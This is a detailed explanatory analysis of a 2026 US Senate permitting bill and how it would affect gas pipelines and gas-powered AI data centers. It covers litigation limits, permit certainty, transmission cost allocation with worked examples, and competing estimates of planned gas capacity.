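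The November text writes the pipeline permit into law, along with several others that the Trump administration had loosened. It also extends the term of general permits from five years to ten and narrows the effects the Corps must consider when writing them. Another suit like the one in Montana would therefore have far fewer grounds. For project-specific permits, Bookbinder says, a court could order the Corps to fix a Clean Water Act violation only if the violation presented an "imminent and substantial danger to human health or the environment."

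### Deadlines for lawsuits and who can bring them

The 150-day limit on NEPA suits, which critics often cite, does little for a pipeline's main approval because the Natural Gas Act already set shorter deadlines. The bill seems to leave those deadlines unchanged. Govinfo's official record of the September text lists the Act's section on pipeline certificates among the laws the bill cites, but not the section that sets the deadlines.

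The old six-year limit did not always apply to the other federal permits that a pipeline or a data center might need. Projects in FAST-41, a federal program for large infrastructure that Congress created in 2015, already had a two-year limit. For interstate gas pipelines, the move from district courts to appeals courts had also largely happened already. Since 2005, most suits over their federal permits have had to start in an appeals court.

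The September text also narrowed the right to sue. Plaintiffs must have commented during the review, and they can sue only over issues they raised themselves. Under the general rule, they could sue over an issue anybody had raised, since the agency had then had a chance to respond. If one group comments only on flooding and another only on noise, the second can't sue over flooding, even if the first decides not to sue and the flooding argument is strong. Bookbinder says the Natural Gas Act and the Federal Power Act already have a similar requirement, which he calls an "enormously problematic 'gotcha.'"

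Plaintiffs must also show "direct harm," which the bill does not define. People living next to a data center's turbines might argue that the review of a distant pipeline ignored the pollution from burning its gas. A judge could decide that the pipeline harms them only indirectly and dismiss the case.

### What a judge can do about a faulty review

The most relevant precedent for a pipeline to a data center is a 2017 case about pipelines supplying Florida power plants. FERC had approved the Sabal Trail pipeline and two connecting lines without estimating the greenhouse gas emissions from the plants that would burn the gas. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FERC should have estimated those emissions and canceled the approvals. Gas kept flowing while FERC added the missing estimate, and FERC approved the pipelines again in March 2018.

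Opponents would find it hard to win that case today. In *Seven County*, the Surface Transportation Board had approved the Utah oil railway after an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The same appeals court canceled the approval, partly because the board had not studied the extra oil drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other. All eight participating justices voted to reverse, although three gave narrower reasons. The majority told judges to defer to agencies. It also said that a flawed impact statement does not necessarily require a court to cancel a project's approval, at least when there is no reason to think a better study would have changed the agency's decision.

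The September text wrote this deference into the statute and removed the judge's remaining discretion. A court that finds a NEPA violation can send the study back to the agency, but the project's approval "shall remain in effect" in the meantime. Bookbinder reports that the November text kept this rule. The September text also barred judges from issuing preliminary injunctions, which stop work while a case is pending, over NEPA violations. Injunctions under other laws would remain possible, but the plaintiff would have to show a "substantial likelihood" of winning rather than just a "likelihood," as before.

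Critics think these limits make NEPA almost worthless. Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, an article for Earthjustice, that the law will be "virtually impossible to enforce" without meaningful remedies, especially against officials acting in bad faith. Bookbinder expects agencies to put in as little effort as possible. He imagines an agency concluding in a two-page impact statement that a coal plant in the middle of a poor neighborhood would have no significant effects. He argues that opponents probably wouldn't sue, because winning would only get them a longer document.

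In *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA* (2026), Steve Vladeck, a law professor who writes mainly about the Supreme Court, called the bill's grid reforms long overdue. But he objected to how sharply the bill would limit judges' role in reviewing unlawful environmental decisions, and he wanted the next Congress to decide.

The bill goes less far beyond *Seven County* than some of the criticism suggests. In his October memo, Bookbinder conceded that the limit on remedies "does not alter the status quo as much as you'd think." Many judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a bad study, because they know the agency will probably reach the same decision after a second one. The bill removes the exceptions, which mattered most to objectors. In those cases, a judge would have stopped a pipeline because the review was very poor or the damage would be permanent.

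### How permit certainty works

Permit certainty applies after a project has its approval. The main rule is in section 1401, and the November version works as follows.

1. It covers federal permits and authorizations of every kind that are in effect on or after November 6, 2026, if the project's sponsor is outside the federal government. The rule is not limited to energy projects.
2. A federal agency may not take new action to revoke, suspend or reopen a permit, or to change it materially.
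3. The agency can act anyway if an exception applies. One exception allows it to respond to a court decision. Another allows it to prevent harm, including harm to human health or the environment, but the harm must be "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate."
4. When the agency relies on the exception for harm, its response must be "narrowly tailored" to the problem.

Earthjustice welcomed the mention of health and the environment, which the September text had left out. But it objected to the word "immediate," also new in November, because a project that slowly raises cancer rates would not meet the test.

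The sponsors also added an exception for actions "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation," and a clause saying that the section does not limit any authority under other laws. Read literally, these provisions would undo most of the rule, since agencies nearly always act under some law or regulation. Earthjustice expects courts to reject that reading because it would make the rest of the section pointless, but it predicts years of litigation over what the words mean.

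In 2011, the EPA withdrew part of the wetlands permit for the Spruce No. 1 coal mine in West Virginia, four years after the Army Corps of Engineers had issued it. An appeals court later held that the Clean Water Act gave the EPA this power. If a future EPA tried to do the same to a pipeline, the company would cite the bill's ban on revoking permits, and the EPA would answer that it was acting under an applicable law. Both would have a reasonable argument.

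Bookbinder reads the provision more broadly. He argues that it "effectively immunizes" any project with a federal permit from changes in federal law. In his view, agencies would not try to apply new rules, because they could owe billions of dollars if they failed to prove that an exception applied.

How much a gas-powered data center benefits depends on which permits it has. The scholars warned that these "forever permits" would protect such data centers, but section 1401 covers federal permits, and a plant on dry private land may have none. If a state agency issued the plant's air permit, the ban would not seem to stop that agency from tightening it later, because it is not a federal agency. The pipeline's FERC certificate and Corps wetlands permit, however, are both federal.

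### Locking in Trump-era approvals

*Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab*, signed by the Center for Biological Diversity and others, argued that the September text would make approvals "effectively irreversible" and keep gas infrastructure and its emissions in place for decades.

The timing supports the critics, because the Trump administration will decide which permits to grant until January 2029, more than two years after the cutoff date in the November text. John Podesta, the former White House climate adviser, predicted a rush of permitting "like you've never seen." Sankar (2026), in *Yes, the Permitting Bill Really Could Lock in Illegal Permits*, defended that prediction and argued that the bill could protect even illegal permits.

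Earthjustice's analysis of the November text explains how this might happen. A new administration could not withdraw a permit it found to be unlawful without a court decision, and somebody else would have to bring the case because the government can't sue itself. Some authorizations can't be challenged in court because they don't count as final decisions, and the deadline for challenging others may have passed. For example, if an agency issued a permit in December 2028, the 150-day limit for suing over its environmental review would run out in May 2029, about four months into the next president's term.

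The groups went too far in claiming that a future Congress would also be "barred" from changing course. The ban in the November text applies to federal departments and agencies, and one Congress can't prevent a later one from amending or repealing a law. Lifting the ban would still require a president's signature and probably 60 votes in the Senate.

Supporters reply that the rule gives the same protection to wind and solar farms, which the president has tried to stop. Under section 1401, the developers of the five suspended offshore wind projects could have pointed to a statute that forbids agencies to suspend permits. That might not have guaranteed them a win, because the administration had cited national security and could have argued that one of the exceptions applied.

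Heatmap News' *What a President Can and Can't Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026) used two earlier disputes as test cases for the September text. One was over Lava Ridge, an Idaho wind farm that the Biden administration approved in December 2024 and the Trump administration canceled in August 2025. A rule like section 1401 would have given its developer a strong argument at the time. Section 1401 won't revive the project, because the November text covers only permits still in effect on November 6, 2026.

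The other was the Keystone XL oil pipeline. President Biden revoked its permit to cross the Canadian border on his first day in office. The November text restricts departments and agencies, so it may not stop a president from personally revoking a permit that a president issued. This gap would rarely affect gas pipelines for data centers because most would not cross a border.

The reply is correct about permits that clean energy projects already hold. The rule immediately protected those permits against the current administration, which poses little threat to gas projects. Gas projects will need the protection mainly after 2029. But the rule doesn't help a wind project that the administration never permits. If agencies approve many pipelines and few wind farms over the next two years, section 1401 will preserve that imbalance.

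On November 9, seventeen state attorneys general wrote to Senate leaders with concerns about permit certainty, Section 401 and the bill's limits on NEPA suits. C2ES Action, the advocacy partner of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, supported the bill and hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to analyze it. In a November 28 letter to the committee leaders, C2ES Action accepted that the attorneys general had raised "hard questions" that reasonable people could weigh differently.

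### Developers' right to sue over denials and delays

Section 1402 is meant to deal with permits that an administration refuses or delays. It lets a developer sue if the government treats its type of project worse than it did in the past. Under the November text, as Earthjustice describes it, the developer must show that agencies are issuing fewer permits for that type of project than before, and that the government denied or delayed the permit in bad faith.

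The look-back period affects who can win a suit. The September text compared current permitting with the previous five years, and the November text extended this to ten. If the period runs back from the date of the suit, a five-year comparison for a solar company suing in January 2028 would start in January 2023 and include only two years under Biden. Ten years would cover his whole term, which should make the drop in solar permits easier to prove.

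The longer period also weakens the case of a gas company that sues a Democratic administration in 2031, because Trump's years would no longer make up most of the comparison. Earthjustice called the change important for this reason, but warned that if the next president continues Trump's policies, eight years of them would dominate the comparison.

The money would come from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that pays claims against the United States without a new vote in Congress. The scholars called the provision a "taxpayer-funded windfall." Opponents also feared that a friendly administration would collude with a developer by settling a weak case for a generous payment. The November text allows payments only under a court order or a court-approved settlement. Earthjustice still wanted a ban on using the fund for compromise settlements.

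This right would do more to protect gas pipelines from stricter treatment in the future than to speed up their approval. FERC already approves nearly every pipeline it rules on, and since 2005 pipeline companies have been able to sue other agencies that fail to act on their permits. The possibility of compensation is new, and it might discourage a future FERC from treating pipelines more strictly, as it did in February 2022 when it adopted a policy of weighing their greenhouse gas emissions. FERC turned that policy back into a draft five weeks later. But a commission that openly applied a stricter standard to every pipeline could still deny that it was acting in bad faith.

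### One pipeline under the old and new rules

The table shows how the November text would apply to a hypothetical 100-mile interstate pipeline to a data center with a gigawatt of gas turbines. The route crosses new land, a state border and several dozen streams. Details on who can sue come from the September text.

| Stage | Before the bill | After the bill | Time saved | What an objector loses |
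|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's environmental review | Two-year limit for an impact statement | Same limit; FERC need not consider research from after the review begins | Some, if FERC would have been late | The chance to make FERC answer new studies |
| State water certification | State has up to a year and can refuse | Pipeline largely exempt | None if the state would have approved during FERC's review; possibly years if it would have refused | The state's veto |
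| Stream and wetland crossings | Corps permit, often a five-year general permit | General permit written into law, with a ten-year term | Usually little | Most grounds for challenging the general permit |
| FERC's decision on public need | Company must show a need | No apparent change | None | Nothing |
| Suit over FERC's certificate | 30 days to ask FERC to reconsider, then 60 days to go to court | No apparent change | None | Nothing |
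| NEPA suit over the Corps' permit | Up to six years | 150 days, limited to issues the plaintiff raised | None directly, though lenders face less risk | Late suits and other people's arguments |
| Court finds the review faulty | Judge can cancel or pause the approval | Approval stands while the agency fixes the study | Months or more, in cases the objector would have won | A halt to construction |
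| New administration takes office | Agencies can try to reopen permits | They need an exception | None | Most of the benefit of persuading a new administration |

If no one opposes the pipeline, the bill does little for the company. FERC has the same two years as before, and states usually consider water certification during FERC's review. The bill helps much more when a state would otherwise have refused certification or a judge would have stopped construction. Pipeline companies therefore value the bill even though its headline deadlines already existed. They can borrow money and order steel with less fear that a late ruling will leave a pipeline half built.

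The gains are larger if the company can expand an existing pipeline, because the NEPA exemption could then remove most or all of the first stage, along with any NEPA suit over FERC's approval. Data center developers already have a good reason to build near existing pipelines, so this may be the more common case.

Objectors can still argue that the public doesn't need the pipeline, because the limit on remedies applies to violations of NEPA, not the Natural Gas Act. That argument worked in 2021, when an appeals court canceled FERC's certificate for the Spire STL pipeline near St. Louis, whose only committed customer was a company under the same ownership. FERC let the pipeline keep running under a temporary certificate and approved it again the next year. A pipeline to a data center would be harder to challenge on this ground if an unrelated company had signed a long contract for the gas,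 since FERC treats such contracts as strong evidence of need.

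## What the bill says about data centers

Most of the help the bill gives gas-powered data centers comes from general rules on pipelines and permits. The provisions aimed at data centers mainly concern how much they pay for the power grid and who bears the cost if one closes. Others deal with electricity generated on site and with towns that have to judge a proposal. Heatmap counted four big policies affecting data centers in the text the Senate passed and advised readers to consider them together.

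### Which data centers have to pay

The passed version of the bill requires FERC to set up ratepayer protections for "certain large computational loads (e.g. data centers)," according to a summary on LegiList, a site that tracks legislation. "Computational loads," meaning demand for electricity from computing, seems to include cryptocurrency mines but leave out steel mills and car factories, even those that use as much power as a data center. "Certain" and "large" suggest a size cutoff, below which a data center would pay like any other business.

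Two related bills from 2026 used different size cutoffs, according to the energy news outlet Latitude Media. H.R. 9340, which a House committee advanced in July, covered loads of 100 megawatts or more, about as much as 80,000 homes use. Senator Heinrich's GRID Savings Act had a higher cutoff. A high cutoff is easier to administer, but it gives developers a reason to build several smaller sites to stay below it. S. 5848, the follow-up bill now before the House, would exempt some data centers that the new law covers.

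FERC does not set transmission rates on the separate grid that serves most of Texas, one of the largest data center markets. Unless the bill extends FERC's authority, the new charges would not apply to a data center in Dallas, for example.

### How utilities charge for transmission

When a large new customer requires a utility to expand its transmission network, the utility can spread the cost across all its customers or charge it to the newcomer. Since 1994, FERC policy has let utilities charge the newcomer the higher of its share of the existing network's cost and the cost of the expansion. Read narrowly, the policy doesn't let them charge both. A commentary in the trade publication Utility Dive explains that FERC saw these as "two measures of a single cost," so charging both would mean charging twice for the same capacity. The commentary argues that this reasoning fails for data centers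 because they both use the existing network and require it to expand.

In practice, other customers have often paid. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC. Its customers as a whole covered most of the cost of connecting large data centers to high-voltage lines, about $4 billion in 2024, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists study reported in Data Center Frontier's *Study Finds $4B in Data Center Grid Costs Shifted to Consumers* (2025). PJM includes these connections in its regional plans, which makes it hard to see whom each one serves.

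The bill's supporters describe the new rule in different ways, and the difference is worth a lot of money. Heinrich's fact sheet on the September text, *How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy* (U.S. Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources), says data centers must pay "all of their associated transmission costs." In *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*, Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) go further. They read the September text as requiring utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to cut what other customers pay. Evergreen Action described the Senate-passed text the same way.

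### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a region's transmission network costs $900 million a year, and its customers draw 9,000 MW at peak demand. Each kilowatt of peak demand then costs $100 a year, and a household that draws two kilowatts pays $200. A data center that needs 1,000 MW moves in. To serve it, the utility builds a line that adds $200 million a year to the network's cost.

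| Arrangement | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year | The household pays per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center and no new line | Nothing | $900 million | $200 |
| Everybody shares the cost of the line | $110 million | $990 million | $220 |
| Data center pays for the line only | $200 million | $900 million | $200 |
| Data center pays for the line and a share of the existing network | $290 million | $810 million | $180 |

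The second row shows the practice that the Union of Concerned Scientists criticized. The third fits Heinrich's promise that families won't pay for data centers, and the last fits Goggin and colleagues' account.

A new data center does not always raise other people's bills, even when everybody shares the cost. If the line cost only $50 million a year, the household's bill would fall to $190, because the data center would pay more toward the old network than it added in new costs. The break-even point in this example is $100 million a year. The rule therefore matters most where the network is already full and new lines are expensive.

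Goggin and colleagues estimate that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers under the September text, $35 billion more than data centers might otherwise pay. Goggin and colleagues work for the consulting firm Grid Strategies, and the philanthropy Arnold Ventures supported their paper. The energy modelers King, Bower and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, also read the September text as forbidding utilities to charge other customers for data center costs, which is one reason they project lower household bills.

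### Deciding who caused a line

The example assumes that everyone knows the line is for the data center, which is reasonable for a short line that ends at the data center's gate. But Paullin (2026) reported in *Are data centers really paying their share?* that regional upgrades are harder to trace. A line across two states might relieve congestion caused by thirty data centers and a growing city, and make blackouts less likely for everybody.

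Suppose FERC decides that the data center in the example caused only half of the new line. The data center would pay $100 million for that half, plus a tenth of the remaining $1 billion, or another $100 million. Other customers would pay $900 million, the same as before it arrived, and the household's $20 saving would disappear. If FERC assigned the data center less than half, the household would pay more than it used to.

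State governments can't solve this alone, because costs cross state borders. Maryland's ratepayer advocate complained to FERC that PJM makes the state's customers pay for data center projects that don't benefit them (Howland, 2026, *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*). Many of the data centers in that dispute are outside Maryland, so the state's regulators can't control what those data centers pay.

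FERC already had authority over these rates but had been slow to use it. In June 2026 it ordered PJM to justify its rules for large loads. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that ratepayer advocates from five states said the order did not address who pays for upgrades to the wider network. A statute that requires FERC to act is a gain for them. But FERC still has to write the rules, and data center companies, utilities and states will probably argue over how much each pays for each large line.

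### Costs the rule leaves out

The rule that Heinrich's fact sheet describes covers only transmission. The largest gap is the cost of power plants.

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. If demand grows faster than supply, the auction price rises and all customers, including households, pay more, even if nobody builds a new transmission line. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $23 billion of the cost of three auctions held in 2024 and 2025 to existing and expected data centers. A transmission charge doesn't recover any of that. The bill could still hold these prices down by bringing more power plants onto the grid, but that depends on how quickly developers build them.

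Another gap is local wires, which federal law generally leaves to the states, along with the rates that households pay. This may matter less than it sounds, because the biggest data centers usually connect directly to high-voltage lines and make little use of local wires. Water is a separate problem, because electricity regulators have no say over who pays if a city has to enlarge its treatment plant to supply a data center's cooling water.

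Latitude Media reported that H.R. 9340, a broader model available to Congress, would have covered power plants and local wires as well as transmission, although it would only have required state regulators to consider making large loads pay. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, which more than 300 organizations have joined, also covers "the generation, the delivery, and the grid upgrades." Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs* pointed out that the pledge is voluntary and does not have the force of law. The permitting bill is narrower than the pledge, but companies have to comply with it.

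In *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, a memo to congressional staff a week before the Senate vote, Cha and Kircher (2026) argued that the bill would speed up data centers "with little or no affordability benefit." The claim of no benefit is hard to reconcile with a charge that moves billions of dollars of transmission costs onto data centers. The claim of little benefit is easier to defend, because a data center boom could raise the price of generation enough to increase households' bills even if they save on transmission.

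### If a data center closes or never opens

A transmission line can last forty years or more, but nobody knows whether a given AI data center will still be running in ten years. Developers also propose the same project in several places and build only one, so a utility may prepare for a data center that is built elsewhere.

Charging the data center for the line protects other customers only as long as the data center keeps paying. Suppose the data center in the invented example closes after five years. The line still costs $200 million a year, and if no new customer takes the data center's place, the remaining customers have to cover all of it. The household's charge rises to about $244, compared with the $200 it paid before the data center came.

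State regulators have started to deal with this through contracts. Since 2025, AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the Columbus area, has required large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The data centers must also show that they can afford it, and they must pay a fee if they cancel. Other utilities ask for collateral, such as a bank guarantee, before ordering equipment.

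The bill includes what Goggin and colleagues call a "Ratepayer Protection Floor." Evergreen Action says the passed version sets minimum safeguards that exceed what many states do now and keep families from paying when a data center shuts down or is never built. But Goggin and colleagues described the floor in the September text as a set of policies that states "could" adopt. Congress has often stopped short of binding minimums in this area. Since 1978, federal law has listed standards that state utility regulators must consider but may reject. If states can also reject the floor's policies, a household's protection will depend on its state.

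Even a strict contract usually covers fewer years than the line will last. In the example, a 15-year commitment would bring in another $2 billion after the data center closed, but the line would cost $7 billion over its remaining 35 years. Another customer might use the line by then, but if none did, households would still owe most of the cost.

Power plants create the same risk on a larger scale. In an October filing separate from the bill, the Energy Department urged FERC to have PJM track whether large projects enter service or are "delayed, reduced, or cancelled," so that the customers responsible for new power plants pay for them. Howland (2026) called the filing rare in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*.

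### Help for towns and counties

The bill also requires the federal government to give local communities technical help in judging data center proposals, according to Evergreen Action. The provision is modest, but it addresses an imbalance between local governments and developers. A rural county may have one planner and a part-time attorney to review a proposal from a company with engineers and lobbyists. The company may also ask officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before it says who will use the building.

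An independent engineer could tell the county how loud the turbines would be at the nearest house, or how much water the site would need in a dry August. The county could then ask for quieter equipment or a different cooling system before it voted. This help gives the county no new power to refuse. It is useful only if it arrives before the zoning hearing, and its value is limited where the county doesn't control the land.

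### Data centers on federal land

The policy of putting AI data centers on federal land predates the bill. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to offer sites to developers who brought enough clean power to run their data centers. Trump revoked that order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with his own. The administration released its AI Action Plan the same day, promising "rapid buildout of data centers," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025).

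Trump's order applies to data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI. It directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases, and it calls for the EPA to identify polluted land that developers could reuse. The order drops the clean power condition, and its list of supporting equipment includes gas turbines, gas pipelines, and coal and nuclear equipment but does not name wind or solar.

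A day later, the Energy Department chose its first four sites, all with a history of nuclear work: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Critics were already worried about the climate and about building on public lands and formerly polluted sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Plan to Speed Permitting for AI Criticized Over Land Use* (2025).

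The bill matters more for data centers on federal land than for those on private land. A data center on federal land needs at least a lease or a right-of-way, and granting either is a federal decision that can require a NEPA review. The bill's changes to those reviews, including its limits on what a judge can do, would then apply directly to the data center and its gas plant, as well as to the pipeline.

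The bill could also make Trump's policy harder to reverse. A future president can revoke the 2025 order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, but the bill's permit certainty provisions would protect approvals that agencies had already given under the order, unless an exception applied.

On November 5, two weeks before the Senate vote, more than 160 groups wrote to Congress asking it to reject permitting reform and keep AI data centers off public lands. *160+ Groups to Congress* (Gladstone, 2026), the Food & Water Watch press release announcing the letter, accuses Big Tech of "eyeing public lands as a way around growing opposition."

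The charge has some merit. Opponents of data centers have won mostly at county zoning meetings, and a county generally can't use zoning to overrule a federal agency's plans for federal land. A developer who expects to lose a local vote therefore has a reason to look for a federal site. State pollution rules usually still apply there, so the gas turbines would need an air permit.

The complaint is mainly about the executive order, though. Rejecting the bill would have left the order and the four sites in place. A ban on data centers on public lands, which opponents also tried to get through Congress, would have dealt with the problem more directly. But keeping data centers off all public land would also exclude places like an old uranium plant that already has high-voltage lines, which is a much better site for a data center than open range or forest.

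### Selling power from an on-site gas plant

A data center that runs on its own gas plant usually has spare turbines to cover for any that are down for repairs. If the site is also connected to the grid, the owner might sell the spare power. The grid operator might also pay for services such as standing ready for an emergency or adjusting output from minute to minute. Critics argue that access to these markets will make on-site gas plants more profitable, leading developers to build more of them and run them longer.

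Heinrich's fact sheet says the September text requires wholesale electricity markets to admit "distributed generation sources and virtual power plants." Distributed generation usually means small generators close to the people who use the power, such as rooftop solar panels. A virtual power plant is a group of home batteries, thermostats and similar devices that one company controls together. In 2020, FERC ordered grid operators to open their markets to such groups, but some have been slow to do it.

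A gigawatt of gas turbines is far larger than a rooftop panel, and whether it benefits depends on how the bill defines these terms. Owners of large plants could already apply to connect to the grid and sell power. Still, the industry seems to see an opportunity. Vincent (2026) told trade readers in *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* that provisions in the Senate-passed text could redefine "behind-the-meter power strategies."

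Some more invented numbers help test the critics' claim. Suppose a 1,000 MW gas plant costs $2.5 billion to build and has 200 MW to spare. The grid pays the owner $100,000 a year for each spare megawatt kept available, which comes to $20 million. The owner also sells the spare power for 3,000 hours a year and makes $20 per megawatt-hour after fuel costs, which adds $12 million. The total is $32 million a year, or about 1.3% of the cost of building the plant.

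The estimate of an extra $32 million a year is probably too high, because the owner can't promise the same turbines to both the grid and the data center for the same emergency. It is also small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that a gigawatt AI data center costs, including its chips. Developers build their own gas plants mainly to open sooner, and few would build one for that extra money.

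The critics have a better argument about the long term, which is that access to the market could turn temporary gas plants into permanent ones. Many developers describe on-site gas as a temporary source of power until the grid can serve them. Suppose the grid connection arrives after five years and the data center no longer needs the plant. The plant could then sell all 1,000 MW, and at the same prices it would earn $160 million a year. The owner has already paid for the turbines, so the plant only has to cover its running costs to be worth keeping. Without access to the market, it might instead sit idle as a backup.

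This doesn't apply to a plant with no grid connection, since it has nobody to sell to. Air permits can also prevent sales. For example, a permit that allows a turbine to run for only a few hundred hours a year in emergencies would not let its owner sell power all summer.

Supporters reply that the grid is short of power and that working generators shouldn't sit idle. The fact sheet says wider market access will help meet growing demand by adding supply. An extra gas turbine might replace an old coal plant on a hot afternoon, which would lower emissions, but it might also take sales from a cleaner or more efficient plant. Market access would also help data centers with batteries or solar panels.

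Evergreen Action responds more broadly that new power lines will make on-site gas less necessary. It says the United States needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage lines a year to clean up its electricity supply but built only about 300 in 2024.

### Whether the charges affect the use of gas

Supporters' best-known reply to the charge that the bill is a giveaway is that data centers will have to pay their own way. This addresses the complaint about electricity bills but not the one about pollution. Someone who lives beside gas turbines might save $20 a year on transmission but would still breathe the exhaust. In the worked example, the data center would owe the same amount for its line whether the electricity came from a wind farm or a gas plant.

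The transmission charge could make on-site gas more attractive to developers, because a data center that never connects to the grid doesn't pay it. In the example, a data center that does connect pays $290 million a year under the strictest version of the rule, instead of $110 million. The extra $180 million adds more than $20 per megawatt-hour, a noticeable increase in the price of grid power.

The transmission charge probably won't increase gas use by much. If opening a year earlier is worth billions of dollars to an AI company, it will take whichever source of power is available first, regardless of the charge. New transmission lines could therefore reduce gas use more than the charge increases it, but only if the lines are built soon enough.

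Data centers that use both on-site power and the grid are harder to assess. A company might generate most of its power from gas on site and keep a small grid connection for emergencies. It would want to pay only for that connection. Other customers may object that the grid has to be ready to supply the whole site if the gas plant fails.

FERC has been handling this problem separately from the bill. In November 2024 it rejected a plan to send more power from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant directly to an Amazon data center next door. In December 2025 it found PJM's rules for such arrangements unclear and told PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service, including some for customers that need the grid for only part of their power. The AI Now Institute's *Mobilize Authority Under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* recommends that FERC keep to the stricter approach of 2024 and warns against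 rules that let AI data centers "soak up available energy." If FERC lets a gas-powered site pay only for the small connection it reserves, data centers that buy their power from the grid will pay most of the bill's new transmission charge.

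## Gas plants planned for data centers and their pollution

In *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab*, the 185 groups cited 189 GW of gas-fired power for data centers. None of it was running at the time of the count, and developers had started building less than a tenth of it. The Center for Biological Diversity told the press that this capacity could power about 189 million homes, which is more than the United States has.

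### What the count includes

The count comes from Global Energy Monitor, a San Francisco nonprofit that keeps a worldwide database of oil and gas plants. Martos (2026), who manages the database, included American plants that developers had announced, were preparing to build or were already building. Each plant's main customer had to be a data center, whether the plant was behind the meter or dedicated to the data center in some other way. The 185 groups took both this number and their early 2024 baseline of roughly 4 GW from WIRED's coverage of the August report.

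The starting point is low because the practice is new. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a report by the data company Cleanview, found that 92% of data center projects with plans to generate their own power had been announced since the beginning of 2025.

The groups also wrote that the US gas fleet could grow by nearly 50%, a figure that covers all gas plants, not just those for data centers. It comes from *Betting big on data centers, U.S. now leads world* (Martos, 2026), the January edition of the same research, which counted 252 GW of gas plants in development at the end of 2025. A little over a third of that was for on-site power at data centers. By August the total had reached 378 GW, enough to expand the fleet by about two-thirds, so the groups could have used a higher number.

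Half of the 378 GW is meant to supply data centers directly. The other half would mostly supply the grid, whose customers include data centers. The groups' examples, 1.3 GW from two Kentucky utilities and 9 GW from Duke Energy, appear to be grid plants.

### Why the totals differ

In August, BloombergNEF, an energy research firm owned by Bloomberg, listed 99 proposed plants with 126 GW of on-site gas capacity, according to *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026). By November, its count had reached 181 GW worldwide, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

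The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) identified 74 gas plants that would connect directly to data centers. Argus Media gives their combined capacity as about 143 GW. In August, BloombergNEF found more plants but less total capacity, so the two lists must differ in what they include or in how they measure plants planned in stages.

Cleanview's total is about 90 GW at 59 data centers. In February it was 56 GW at 46 data centers, according to the American Public Power Association. Supporters of the bill also use Cleanview's total. Evergreen Action describes it as gas power that developers want to build on site, but Thomas describes it as power from any on-site source. DiChristopher and Staines (2026), writing for S&P Global, put gas at 80% of such projects. If the same share applied to Cleanview's list, the gas plants would total about 72 GW.

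| Count | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Martos, August 2026 | All US gas plants in development | 378 GW |
| Martos, August 2026 | US gas plants in development mainly for data centers | 189 GW |
| EconoTimes, November 2026 | US gas plants proposed alongside data centers, from BloombergNEF | 165 GW |
| Argus Media, mid-2026 | 74 gas plants connected directly to data centers | 143 GW |
| Day and Chediak, August 2026 | 99 on-site gas plants, from BloombergNEF | 126 GW |
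| Thomas, mid-2026 | On-site power of any type at 59 data centers | 90 GW |

The lists also differ on whether plans are growing. Martos found that plans for data center gas plants nearly doubled in the first half of 2026. Rives and Dlin (2026), using S&P Global's data on all new fossil fuel plants, reported that plans lost momentum in the second quarter. Analysts told them that local opposition to data centers had added to uncertainty in the market.

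### How much developers are building

About 2 GW of Cleanview's 90 GW was operating in mid-2026, at four projects. Most of that belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, which runs about 1.5 GW of gas turbines for its Colossus data centers near Memphis. Another 1 GW or so was under construction. About 32 GW had permits, but construction hadn't started, and the remaining 54 GW or so existed only as announcements and early plans.

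Martos puts the capacity under construction much higher, at 16.9 GW. Her definition is broader because it includes dedicated plants that aren't behind the meter. Thomas also checks each site against satellite images, so he may count a project as under construction later than its owner does. By either count, most of the 189 GW is still only planned.

Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview and wrote its report, estimates that about 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically begun operating, according to Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas-fired power projects*. At that rate, about 57 of the 189 GW would begin operating. The rate could be lower this time because many of the proposals are new and many developers want the same equipment, or higher because AI companies have more money than the usual buyer of a power plant. Martos said in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out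 is coming — maybe* (2026) that it is "nearly impossible nowadays" to tell serious proposals from "pie in the sky."

Forecasts for the next few years are far below the planned totals. Thomas expects about 3 GW of on-site power to be running by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW a year later. DiChristopher and Staines report a forecast that on-site plants will serve 22 to 32 GW by 2030. Even the low end of that range would be about ten times what is running now.

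### Fifteen billion cubic feet a day

The 185 groups also wrote that data centers could consume 15 billion cubic feet of gas a day by 2035. The number comes from a September 2026 BloombergNEF forecast and is more than double the firm's previous forecast of 6.9 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *US AI data centers projected to become the fifth-largest natural gas consumer*.

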